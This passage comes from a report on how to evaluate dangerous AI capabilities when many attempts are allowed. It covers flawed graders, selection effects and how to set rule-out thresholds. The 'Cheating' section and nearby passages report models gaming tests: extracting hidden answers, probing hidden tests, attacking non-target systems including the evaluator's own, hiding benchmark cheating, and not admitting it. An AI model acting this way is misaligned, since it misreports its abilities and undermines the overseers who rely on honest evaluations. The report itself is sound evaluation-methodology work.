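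The best-documented example comes from the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where a solution counts only if it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any issue they found. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

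In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests, for instance, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, so they were much more likely than the rest to have bad tests. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 have the same fault. The audit did not examine dangerous-capability tests, but it shows that flawed grading can look like a limit on ability. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and bad tests accounted for part of the remaining gap to 100%.

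The same flaws can also make a pass misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the hidden tests required. An engineer who had never seen the notes could have written a good solution and still failed those tests.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. A later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

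### Cheating

A model can also satisfy the grader without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

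The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each treatment depends on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have failed, which may understate the ability of a model that took a shortcut through a task it could have done. Discarding them assumes that they resemble the remaining attempts, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. Counting them as successes assumes that the model could have done the work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied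 instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's capability, even with repeated sampling. If a model cheats on half of its attempts, ten attempts include only five honest ones, so the reported pass@10 is closer to a pass@5. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

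AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports newer cases from dangerous-capability tests. Every model the institute checked tried to cheat on at least some cyber tasks. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not the target. On one task that a configuration error had made impossible, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected them.

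Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. The models in AISI's tests did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's reasoning helps only sometimes. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorized action 40% of the time.

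Whether a shortcut should count depends on whether a real actor could use it. A model that finds the flag in a published solution has shown very little, because a real target has no published solution. But in one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular vulnerability, and overloaded the server instead. Although CAISI rightly treats this as cheating on a test of whether the model can exploit that vulnerability, an attacker who only wanted the server to go down would have succeeded. The evaluator should record such an attempt as a failure at the intended task and consider separately what it shows about the model.

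### Reading the attempts

Reading every passing attempt is the most direct check, and it takes the least work when successes are rare. In the example with 10,000 attempts, only 200 passed. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the model ever solved a task, one confirmed success per task is enough. To estimate pass@k for a smaller k, the evaluator has to read all the passing attempts and count the real successes.

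Transcripts of long agent runs can still take too much time to review by hand. CAISI found manual review of all its logs infeasible and warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. It instead uses three AI models as reviewers. Each gets the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, and rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10. The system flags a transcript if the average is at least 5, and humans then check the apparent cases of successful cheating. CAISI found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much, because people could remove false alarms more easily than find missed cases.

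If the evaluator reads only the passes, every correction lowers the score. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to stop there. The failures also need checking, but a small random sample can miss many correct attempts. If an evaluator reads 100 of the 9,800 failures and finds no correct attempts, as many as 3% of the failures could still be correct. That would be nearly 300 hidden successes, more than the number of recorded passes.

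It makes more sense to choose failures to review by task, starting with tasks the model never passed, because a broken grader rejects every correct attempt at a task. This is close to what OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, which required at least 828 reviews, with six reviewers for each of 138 problems. Reading failures can also uncover problems unrelated to the grader. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use.

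### A second grader

Suppose an attempt counts only if two graders accept it, and each has a false-accept rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, both accept one in 10,000 wrong attempts, and the false pass@100 falls from 63% to 1%. The pair also rejects more correct attempts. If each grader accepts 90% of them, the pair accepts only 81%.

A second grader helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as with panels of judges. *AutoRefine* (2026) deliberately changed a quarter of the labels on two sets of code changes, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review them. The reviewer kept 19 of the 22 bad changes wrongly labelled as passing in one set and 10 of 11 in the other. The researchers had told it to favour keeping good changes, so a stricter prompt might catch more. A different kind of check, such as a program that inspects the system's final state, is more likely to help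 here too.

The second check should also stay secret where possible. CAISI recommends scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about, such as extra tests with different values. In a July 2026 cyber test, OpenAI agents learned from published material that the benchmark checked both the flag and the method, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*.

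### Testing the grader on known wrong answers

An evaluator can also give the grader attempts known to be wrong and count how many it accepts. The simplest is an attempt that does nothing, which should fail every task. Attempts that resemble the tested model's actual mistakes are more useful, since a grader that rejects crude errors may accept subtle ones.

Estimating f, the rate at which the grader accepts wrong attempts, takes many examples if k is large. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 3,000 wrong attempts, and the grader must reject all of them. Even then, the false pass@100 could be almost 10%. It is easy to generate this many wrong attempts by altering answers automatically, but for a biology protocol an expert may have to write each one, or confirm that a plausible protocol would fail.

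The same tests help evaluators choose how strict a grader should be. *VeRA* (2026) tested a judge by giving it five answers to a mathematics problem, two from a program that solves the problem and three altered versions. Passing a problem when the judge classified at least four answers correctly led to one false acceptance and three false rejections among 50 problems. Requiring all five removed the false acceptance but raised the false rejections to 14. An evaluator who chooses the rule based only on false acceptances may miss real capabilities.

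Graders that give partial credit need their own tests. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) constructed pairs of attempts that ended with the same progress, one honest and one designed to score higher. A grader that gave credit for the best point reached during an attempt scored the designed versions 0.25 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also missed all 14 cases in which the agent later undid some of its work. Two model judges scored the designed versions only about 0.02 higher, and one detected 10 of the 14 reversals while the other detected 12, though attacks aimed at those judges worked better. Scoring only the final state removed the problem in this experiment, but it wouldn't suit dangerous tasks where the harm can be done before the end, such as when a model steals a file and then loses access to the network.

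## What if the selection cannot be reproduced?

To check a score for the errors described so far, an outsider has to repeat the procedure that produced it, and companies often leave part of that procedure out. Suppose a company reports that its model solves 60% of the tasks in a test, with 16 attempts at each. The 60% may depend on three separate choices:

- For each task, a private scoring model picked one of the 16 attempts.
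- The company tried eight agent set-ups (combinations of prompts, tools and software) and reported the one that did best.
- It plotted the score for every k from 1 to 64 and settled on 16 after seeing where the curve flattened.

Each of these choices can raise the score without any change in the model, and each needs a different check.

### Private scoring models

The May 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compares several companies' models and sometimes gives two scores for one benchmark, labelled "single attempt" and "multiple attempts". On the science questions of GPQA, Grok 3 rises from 80.2% to 84.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 78.2% to 84.8%. Google explains in a note that the higher Grok score used majority voting over 64 answers, while the higher Claude score used "internal scoring with parallel test time compute". This means Claude produced several answers in parallel and Anthropic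 used its own scoring method to choose among them. The note doesn't give the number of answers or the scoring method for Claude, so an outsider working from the card alone could repeat only Grok's selection.

Readers can also easily overlook a selection. Google states that its own scores are pass@1 unless it indicates otherwise. In a separate note, it says that its software for SWE-bench Verified draws several attempts and re-scores them using the model's own judgement. The table lists 63.2% for that benchmark in a row with no label for single or multiple attempts.

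Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) mixes two measures in one row. On problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Deep Think's 60.7% is pass@1, while the other models' scores come from a public leaderboard and are "best of 32". The extra attempts favour the other models, so the comparison probably understates Deep Think's lead. But "best of 32" leaves unclear how the best attempt was picked. If a judge without the answers picked it, a user with the same judge could get that score. If the grader picked it, the score is closer to pass@32.

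### Limits on a score that nobody can repeat

An outsider who can run the model can still work out roughly where such a score should fall. As with an actor's verifier, the limits are pass@1 for a random pick and pass@k for a perfect one. (Since a selector can do worse than random, the strict lower limit is pass^k, because even the worst possible pick succeeds if all k attempts are correct.)

Suppose the outsider makes 16 attempts at each task and finds a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@16 of 75%. The share of the gap that the company's selector closes is:

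(reported score − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1) = (60 − 30) / (75 − 30) = 67%

That would make it a strong selector, since the majority vote and the average-probability rule in the earlier examples closed less than a quarter of the gap. If the company had reported 85%, selection among 16 attempts could not explain the score, so the company must have used a better set-up or more attempts, or been lucky.

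These limits are sometimes enough for a decision. If even pass@16 is too low to cause concern, or pass@1 is already high enough to cause it, the decision doesn't depend on how the selector works. The evaluator needs to know more about the selector only when the threshold for concern falls between the two scores.

The upper limit is much less useful if the company doesn't disclose k. In the earlier example with widely spread task difficulties and an average success rate of 2%, pass@10 was 13% and pass@1,000 was 61%. On a multiple-choice test like GPQA, the upper limit is of little use even when k is known, because random guessing alone can bring it close to 100%.

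An outsider can often raise the lower limit by trying selectors that anyone can use, such as majority voting or a published reward model. If one of these reaches 50% in the example, an actor can get at least 50% without the company's selector.

A private selector helps users only if it runs inside the product they use. Deep Think explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, and Google took its scores from the Gemini app, so any selection inside the product also helps the app's users and is already included in their pass@1. If the selector stays inside the company, users have to rely on their own verifier.

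### Picking the best set-up

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have good reason to try several set-ups, because a determined actor would. METR (2024) recommends using the highest-performing version of the model and its software. The evaluator can run several versions and select the best, or justify a choice in advance, for instance by showing that one version did best on a relevant benchmark.

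If evaluators pick the best set-up and report the same results they used to pick it, the score will be inflated. Suppose eight set-ups all have a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator tests each with one attempt at each of 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is about 6.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the eight scores will be about 39% on average, even though all the set-ups are equally good.

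The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the set-up on one group of tasks and measuring it on another. Fresh attempts at the same tasks also remove the luck of the first round, but not any advantage from tuning the prompts to those tasks.

An inflated score errs on the safe side when the aim is to rule out a capability. It is more misleading in comparisons, where a company might try twenty set-ups for its new model and only one for the old. In the Deep Think card, Google reports the highest leaderboard result available for Grok 4, which used a custom prompt. This favours a competitor, but the table still compares a selected set-up with unselected ones.

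A company may also want to keep its best set-up secret. A comment under the forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that the company should report the score from a simpler set-up that it can describe, and state that the secret one does better. Outsiders can reproduce that score and use it as a lower limit.

### Selection by a human expert

Sometimes a person makes the selection, as in expert best-of-N, a method that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 for tasks that a model almost never completes alone. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. At each step of the task, the model generates N possible continuations, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert reads down the list and selects the first continuation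 they believe will make progress. The model then continues from there.

The method also tries to estimate how often the model would have succeeded without the expert. If the expert chooses the continuation in position i, the method assigns that step a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These values add up to 1 over an infinite list of positions, so they form a valid probability distribution. Multiplying the probabilities assigned to each step gives the estimate for the whole task.

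No step can count for more than 1/2, even if every continuation on the list would have worked, so a model that never makes a mistake would get an estimate of about 0.1% on a ten-step task. The correct value for a step depends on the share of continuations that would have made progress, which the expert doesn't record because they stop at the first good one.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, using 16 continuations per step and three guided runs per task. It underestimated the success rate on every task. On the trivial task of repeatedly doubling a number, the model succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, about what eight first choices in a row would give. The estimates also didn't put the tasks in the right order. A task with a true success rate of 3% got an estimate of 0.8%, while one with a true rate of 91% got 0.2%.

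No formula can repair the estimates afterwards. An evaluator could take an easy task and keep adding trivial steps, such as printing a fixed message. Each added step halves the estimate without making success noticeably less likely. Eventually, the easy task has the same estimate as a very hard one, so the estimate alone can't distinguish them.

A guided run is still useful evidence about what an expert and a model can do together. An actor with similar expertise could select continuations in the same way, although that actor may also need less help. To make the selection easier to check, the evaluator should save all the continuations at each step so that a second expert can choose from the same list without knowing what the first one picked.

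### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues also proposed splitting a task into milestones that the model must pass in order. The evaluator prepares the starting state for each milestone, as if the model had already passed the earlier ones, and measures the success rate from there. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of the success rate for the whole task.

The milestone method can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If a task has four milestones and the model passes each 10% of the time, a complete run succeeds once in 10,000. To estimate that rate with a standard error of half its true value, the evaluator would need about 40,000 complete runs, but only about 144 runs at each milestone.

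The estimate is too low if the model can also reach the goal by another route. Højmark and colleagues made 100 complete runs of each task and scored them under two rules. The stricter rule required the model to submit the right result at every milestone, in order, as well as the right final answer. The other required only the right final answer. Under the stricter rule, the milestone method worked well, and the true rate fell outside its 97.5% interval on one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate was above the interval on seven. The table shows five of the tasks.

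| Task | Right final answer | Also passed every milestone in order | Milestone estimate (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% (0.3%) |
| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 30% | 36% (45%) |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 46% | 39% (48%) |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 58% | 56% (65%) |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 96% | 95% (97%) |

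The final result is usually what matters in a dangerous-capability evaluation, so the first column is the relevant one. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, which should have helped the milestone method. They expect a larger bias on complex tasks such as debugging a large program, where a programmer can fix the errors in many orders. However, only one of the ten tasks had a true success rate below 20%, so the experiment offers little evidence about the rare successes for which evaluators most need the method.

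A record with no successes can support very different conclusions, depending on what happens after a failure. Phuong and colleagues gave two early Gemini models a task with four milestones, and both failed all ten unguided runs at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tries an actor could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each go at a milestone as one try. At 97.5% confidence, the lower bound is 169 tries if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps every milestone it has passed.

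The gap is so large because 40 failures are still consistent with a success rate of almost 9% at every milestone. At that rate, a complete run succeeds about once in 17,000 attempts, but an actor who can save progress needs only four successes in total and gets them within 11 tries about 1.2% of the time. Both figures also assume that the model never does better in real use than from the prepared states, and that no other route exists. The record can't confirm either assumption, and the results from Højmark and colleagues give good reason to doubt the second.

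### Choosing k after seeing the results

A company that plots success against k will usually want to quote one point on the curve. A 95% interval for that point is reliable if the company chose k in advance. If it looked at the whole curve first, it was more likely to choose a point that was too high by chance.

Suppose the true score is the same at ten values of k, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Neighbouring points on a real curve use many of the same attempts, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

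Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied curves for the answer that a verifier scores highest among k answers. To keep a choice valid even when someone makes it after seeing the curve, they calculate a band that contains the whole true curve with 95% probability. The k with the highest lower limit is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the true best k, however the reader found it. If one model's lower limit is above another's upper limit at some k, the reader can also conclude that the first model is better at that k.

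Such a band takes far more data than the curve itself. With 100 questions and 64 values of k, 64 answers per question are enough to estimate every point on the curve, or 6,400 in total. A standard design with a fixed number of answers needs 192,000 to get a band of about 3 points on either side. Sarkar and Baichoo's method needed 79,133.

Their method needs fewer answers because it separates variation between questions from variation between repeated draws on the same question. At k = 64, differences between questions account for about three-quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer is correct. These differences needn't add any uncertainty if the evaluator only wants a result for these 100 questions. The method therefore draws two new sets of answers to every question in each round and uses the disagreement within each pair to estimate the remaining uncertainty. The comparison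 with 192,000 slightly overstates the saving. In tests on stored data, the method used about 26% fewer answers than the most efficient alternative with the same guarantee.

Some of the sampling is unavoidable because verifiers give their highest scores to some rare wrong answers. A wrong answer of this kind that appears once in 700 attempts will be selected in about 9% of batches of 64, and an evaluator has to draw about 2,000 answers to be confident that none this common exists.

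The method also works for pass@k. This score never falls as k grows, so a company that wants a low score can quote a small k. A full band is probably too expensive for agent tasks. At the $10 per run that AISI paid for its long cyber tasks, 79,133 runs would cost almost $800,000. Choosing k from the actor's attempt budget before running the test, and publishing that choice, is much cheaper.

### Repeating the output and repeating the result

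Reproducing a result can mean getting the same output again or getting a similar success rate from new attempts. The same output often can't be generated again, even at temperature 0. Websites and other tools may also return different results, and the developer may have updated the model.

Matching the success rate is more realistic than reproducing the selection, and usually more useful. If a company reports 12 successes in 100 attempts and an outsider gets 5 in 100, the results are compatible, since a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. If the outsider gets none, something in the procedure has almost certainly changed.

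One alternative is to check individual outputs by running the model again and accepting the original if the new output is similar enough, but this can fail. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (Alimoğlu, 2026) shows how, using a workflow in which a language model answered general-knowledge questions. A program compared two answers by converting each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measuring the distance between the lists. Alimoğlu chose one tolerance for all questions. On new questions, the check accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

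Those results look excellent because answers to different questions are easy to tell apart. When Alimoğlu had a model write confident false answers to the right questions, the check accepted 27 of 29, even after comparing each with five new runs. One false answer reversed the order of two Civil War battles but was still well within the tolerance because it was about the same subject as the true answer.

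More runs gave a more precise estimate of the distance between the false answer and the honest ones, but this didn't help because that distance was already below the tolerance. The tolerance was set at 0.608 to allow for the questions on which honest answers vary most, although honest answers were typically only 0.088 apart.

Alimoğlu got better results by setting a separate tolerance for each question, based on how much the new runs differed from one another. With five runs, the separate tolerances caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of the 15 honest ones, while the best single tolerance that rejected no honest answers caught 9. But with three runs, the separate tolerances rejected 3 honest answers, and even with five they missed the reversed battles. The experiment was small and used one artificial workflow, so these rates may not carry over to other systems.

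For a dangerous-capability test, the outsider should grade each new attempt for success and compare the success rates rather than the similarity of the transcripts. A transcript in which the model breaks into a server can look almost the same as one in which it fails at the last step.

### What a third party needs

A third party can check much more if the company shares its records, and some of the checks don't require running the model.

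| The company shares | What a third party can do |
|---|---|
| All attempts, including failures | Grade them again and calculate pass@1 and pass@k |
| The selector's score for each attempt, and the selection rule | Repeat the selection, and see how the result changes with k |
| The selector, or a way to submit attempts to it | Test it on new attempts, including ones known to be wrong |

If the selector is a trade secret, the company can keep it on its own servers and return only the scores. Those scores are enough to find out how often the selector rates a wrong attempt above a correct one.

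The records must also be complete. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts, ten of which succeed, and hands over those ten with 90 of the failures. The success rate will appear to be 10% instead of 1%, and every check in the table will confirm it. In Alimoğlu's system, the party running the model publishes each record's digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The digest makes later changes detectable, but the party can still leave out an unfavourable record before publishing any digests. An outsider therefore needs an independent count of the attempts, perhaps from the server's usage logs.

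Sometimes only one successful transcript is available, and nobody can reproduce it. If the transcript is genuine and a check confirms the success, it proves that the model produced that output at least once. If an expert guided the run, it proves only what the expert and the model did together. A third party who sees no success in 100 new attempts hasn't refuted the original result, because a model with a 1% success rate fails all 100 attempts 37% of the time.

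The transcript can't show how often the model succeeds. One success in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and if the company doesn't disclose the number of attempts, readers can't calculate even that range. The rate may matter little to someone who already has an output they can reuse, such as a working program, but it matters a great deal to a company deciding on a release, which has to estimate how many other users could get the same result.

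## How should a threshold be set when many attempts are allowed?

Before a release, a company needs a rule-out threshold, meaning a result below which it will conclude that the model lacks the capability of concern. When an actor can retry, the threshold has to limit the actor's chance of success over the whole attempt budget. The evaluator can settle it in six steps before the first run:

1. Name the actor and the outcome.
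2. Work out the attempt budget, k, from the actor's money and time, including the cost of checking.
3. Choose the highest chance of success that the company will tolerate.
4. Convert that chance to a success rate per attempt.
5. Calculate how many attempts the test needs.
6. Write down what each possible result will mean.

In this example, an actor searches for a flaw in a private copy of a program. The actor can tell whether an attempt worked, and the only consequence of a failure is its cost.

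### From an actor to a success rate

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes RAND, a US research institute, whose description of an attacker is specific enough to use. The attacker is one person with broad information security skills who spends several weeks and up to $10,000 on the operation. For this example, the outcome is finding at least one exploitable flaw in the chosen program.

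Suppose an attempt costs $10, about what AISI paid for each long cyber run, and checking each result takes an hour of the attacker's time, worth $90. Then $10,000 covers 100 attempts. Four 40-hour weeks allow 160 checks, so money is the tighter limit and k is 100. If a program could check the results for free, the same money would cover 1,000 attempts.

The tolerated chance has to be a number. RAND's text describes a system that can "likely" stop such attackers, and the review points out that "likely" could be a probability. Suppose the company tolerates a 10% chance that this attacker succeeds. If ten such attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, so a company that wants to keep the combined chance at 10% should set k to 1,000.

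The highest acceptable success rate per attempt is then:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/100) = 0.105%

This is about one success in 950 attempts.

### What a test without a success can rule out

If a model's true success rate is p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

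For large n this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Medical researchers have long used it for complications that did not occur in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero. The usual pass@k formulas make this mistake easy. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that they give a task with no successes an estimate of zero and an estimated standard error of zero.

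Putting the upper bound into the formula for pass@k gives 1 − 0.05^(k/n). The table shows the result for an actor with 100 attempts.

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound per attempt | Upper bound on pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 2,844 | 0.105% | 10% |

Ten failures, the most that Anthropic's earlier ten-try rule could produce, rule out almost nothing for this actor. Even a test with as many attempts as the actor has leaves an upper bound of 95%. To bring the bound down to 10%, the evaluator needs 2,844 attempts without a success, or about 28 times k:

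n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.90) = 28.4 × k

The multiple depends on the tolerated chance. It is 4.3 for a tolerance of 50% and 298 for a tolerance of 1%.

At $10 per attempt with automatic grading, the test costs about $28,000, nearly three times what the actor can spend. A company can afford that for one task, but 50 such tasks would cost $1.4 million.

The 95% is also a choice. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the required strength of evidence from two judgments: how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one, and how likely the model seemed to be dangerous before testing. Suppose a mistaken release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to have no ability or a success rate of exactly 0.105%. It would take 4,371 failed attempts to reduce the odds of danger from 1:1 to the required 1:100.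 If the odds started at 1:20, 1,528 failed attempts would be enough. Real models can have rates between or above these two values, so the calculation is only a guide.

All these numbers hold only if the attempts are independent. If the evaluator spreads 2,844 attempts over 100 prompts, the roughly 28 attempts with the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.1, a standard correction reduces the 2,844 attempts to the equivalent of about 760 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

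### How verifier errors and costly failures change the budget

An actor with a poor verifier is less likely to succeed in 100 attempts, so the test needs fewer attempts. If the verifier randomly rejects half of all correct attempts, the actor's 100 attempts are equivalent to about 50 with a perfect verifier, and 1,422 failures are enough.

False acceptances matter most to an actor who can act only once. The earlier verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones. If such an actor uses it with 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt can be as high as 0.28% while keeping verified success at 10%, and the test needs about 1,080 failures. Raising the actor's budget to 1,000 attempts increases that number only to 1,215, because the verifier's mistakes already limit what the actor can achieve. If the actor can instead act on every accepted attempt, false acceptances don't reduce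 the chance of success, and the test for 100 attempts needs 2,559 failures.

The budget falls much more when a failure may end the actor's campaign. The next table applies the earlier formula to this case, again with a limit of 100 attempts, a perfect verifier and a tolerated chance of 10%.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Highest acceptable rate per attempt | Attempts needed without a success |
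|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.105% | 2,844 |
| 1% | 0.17% | about 1,770 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 272 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 56 |

A company could save a lot of money by assuming that defenders are alert and running shorter tests, but it could underestimate the risk. Suppose it assumes a 10% chance that defenders catch the actor after each failure, and stops testing after 272 attempts. If the true chance is 1%, the actor could have up to a 46% chance of success. The evaluator should therefore use a shorter test only with evidence about the defenders or the verifier, and otherwise use the top row of the table.

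### Ruling out, ruling in and neither

The simplest decision rule is to clear the model only if it never succeeds in 2,844 attempts. However, a safe model can fail this test. If the true success rate is one in 10,000, the actor has only a 1% chance of success, but the model will succeed at least once in about a quarter of such tests. Allowing one success would reduce these false alarms to about 8%, but the test would need about 4,500 attempts. Allowing two would reduce them to about 2% and require about 6,000 attempts.

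*CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software that controls simulated robots, suggests adding attempts in stages, as long as the early results leave a realistic chance of passing. The evaluator has to plan the stages in advance. Suppose a company runs 2,844 attempts, sees one success, and only then decides to extend the test to 4,500, hoping to see no more. The chance of clearing a model that is exactly at the limit rises from 5% to 7.6%.

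If the rule allows no successes, testing can stop at the first success without causing this problem, because the model has already failed the test. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will have its first success after 100 attempts on average, so mainly models that are likely to pass will need the full number of attempts.

To rule the capability in, the evaluator needs a lower bound on the success rate, because one success doesn't show that this actor would probably succeed. The standard lower bound is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this bound to decide whether a change has really improved an agent. After one success in 100 attempts, the lower bound on pass@100 is 5% and the upper bound is 99%, so the evaluator can't rule the capability in or out.

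Suppose the company counts the capability as present when the actor has at least a 50% chance. Three successes in the first 100 attempts are enough to show that with 95% confidence. The full rule for this task could then be:

- No confirmed success in 2,844 attempts rules the capability out.
- Three or more confirmed successes in the first 100 attempts rule it in.
- Any other result leaves the question open, and the company treats the threshold as crossed until better evidence settles it.

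A person has to confirm each success, because a grader that accepts one in 1,000 wrong attempts will produce about three false successes in 2,844 attempts. If the grader also rejects 10% of correct attempts, the test needs about 3,160 attempts instead of 2,844.

Kaur recommends registering the decision criteria, the sampling plan and the rate that the test should detect before any deployment decision. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise advises choosing attempt budgets in advance and reporting results for several, so that readers considering a different actor can find the budget closest to that actor's.

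### One task or a share of the tasks

A test with many tasks also needs a threshold for how many tasks the model may pass. The right number depends on how the tasks relate to the harm.

If the tasks are alternative routes to the same harm, an actor needs to succeed at only one. Suppose a test has 20 such tasks and the actor has a 10% chance of success on each with 100 attempts. An actor who can make 100 attempts at every task has an 88% chance of at least one success. With only 100 attempts in total, the chance is 10% however the actor divides them among the tasks.

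If an actor must complete the tasks in order, ruling out one step protects against the whole sequence, provided the actor cannot bypass that step or have someone else do it.

Other tests use tasks as samples of a general skill, such as finding flaws in software. For these tests, a company might set the threshold at solving half of the tasks. A single success shouldn't decide the result, because a model with a one-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt on each of 20 tasks is almost certain to succeed at least once if it makes 2,844 attempts at each.

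When a test measures a general skill, the number of tasks also limits what the test can show. If a model can do none of 20 randomly chosen tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar tasks it can do is still 14%. More attempts at the same 20 tasks won't reduce that bound.

### When the test is unaffordable

Suppose the evaluator can pay for only 300 attempts at the task, and all of them fail. The upper bound on pass@100 is then 63%, far above the tolerated 10%. The evaluator has several options, each with a serious weakness.

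The evaluator could extrapolate from other tasks by assuming a spread of difficulties. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) notes that if some problems are never solved and k is far larger than the number of attempts made, the upper bound on pass@k is close to 100%. A much lower forecast therefore depends on the assumed spread, which is least certain for the hardest tasks.

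Testing easier tasks, such as single stages of a longer task, can save far more runs. Suppose the task has four stages, and any failure sends the actor back to the beginning. Under the model that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use, four failures in four tries at each stage are enough to keep the chance of success in 100 complete runs below 10%. This takes 16 single-stage runs instead of 2,844 complete ones. If the actor can save progress and make 100 tries at single stages, those 16 failures rule out almost nothing, and the evaluator needs 43 failures at each stage.

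The saving disappears as the model improves. Once it passes three of the four stages every time, the last stage alone needs 2,844 failures. The calculation also assumes that success at one stage doesn't make success at the next more likely. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. If one campaign in ten happens to use an approach that works at every stage, and the others never succeed, a fresh try at either of two stages succeeds 10% of the time. Multiplying those rates gives a 1% chance of passing both with one try at each, but the actual chance is 10%.

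A company can build in a safety margin by setting the threshold at an earlier sign of the capability, such as the model completing three of the four stages. This sign is easier to detect, but nobody knows how far it is from the dangerous capability itself. The next model might complete all four stages, or several generations might fail the last one while the company pays for safeguards it doesn't need.

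The company could also treat the threshold as crossed. Unlike the other options, this doesn't depend on an untested assumption about the model, so it is the best default when the possible harm is severe. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. However, a harmless model then gets the same restrictions as a dangerous one. A company that wants to avoid those restrictions also has a reason to assume an actor with less money, because testing with a smaller k costs less.

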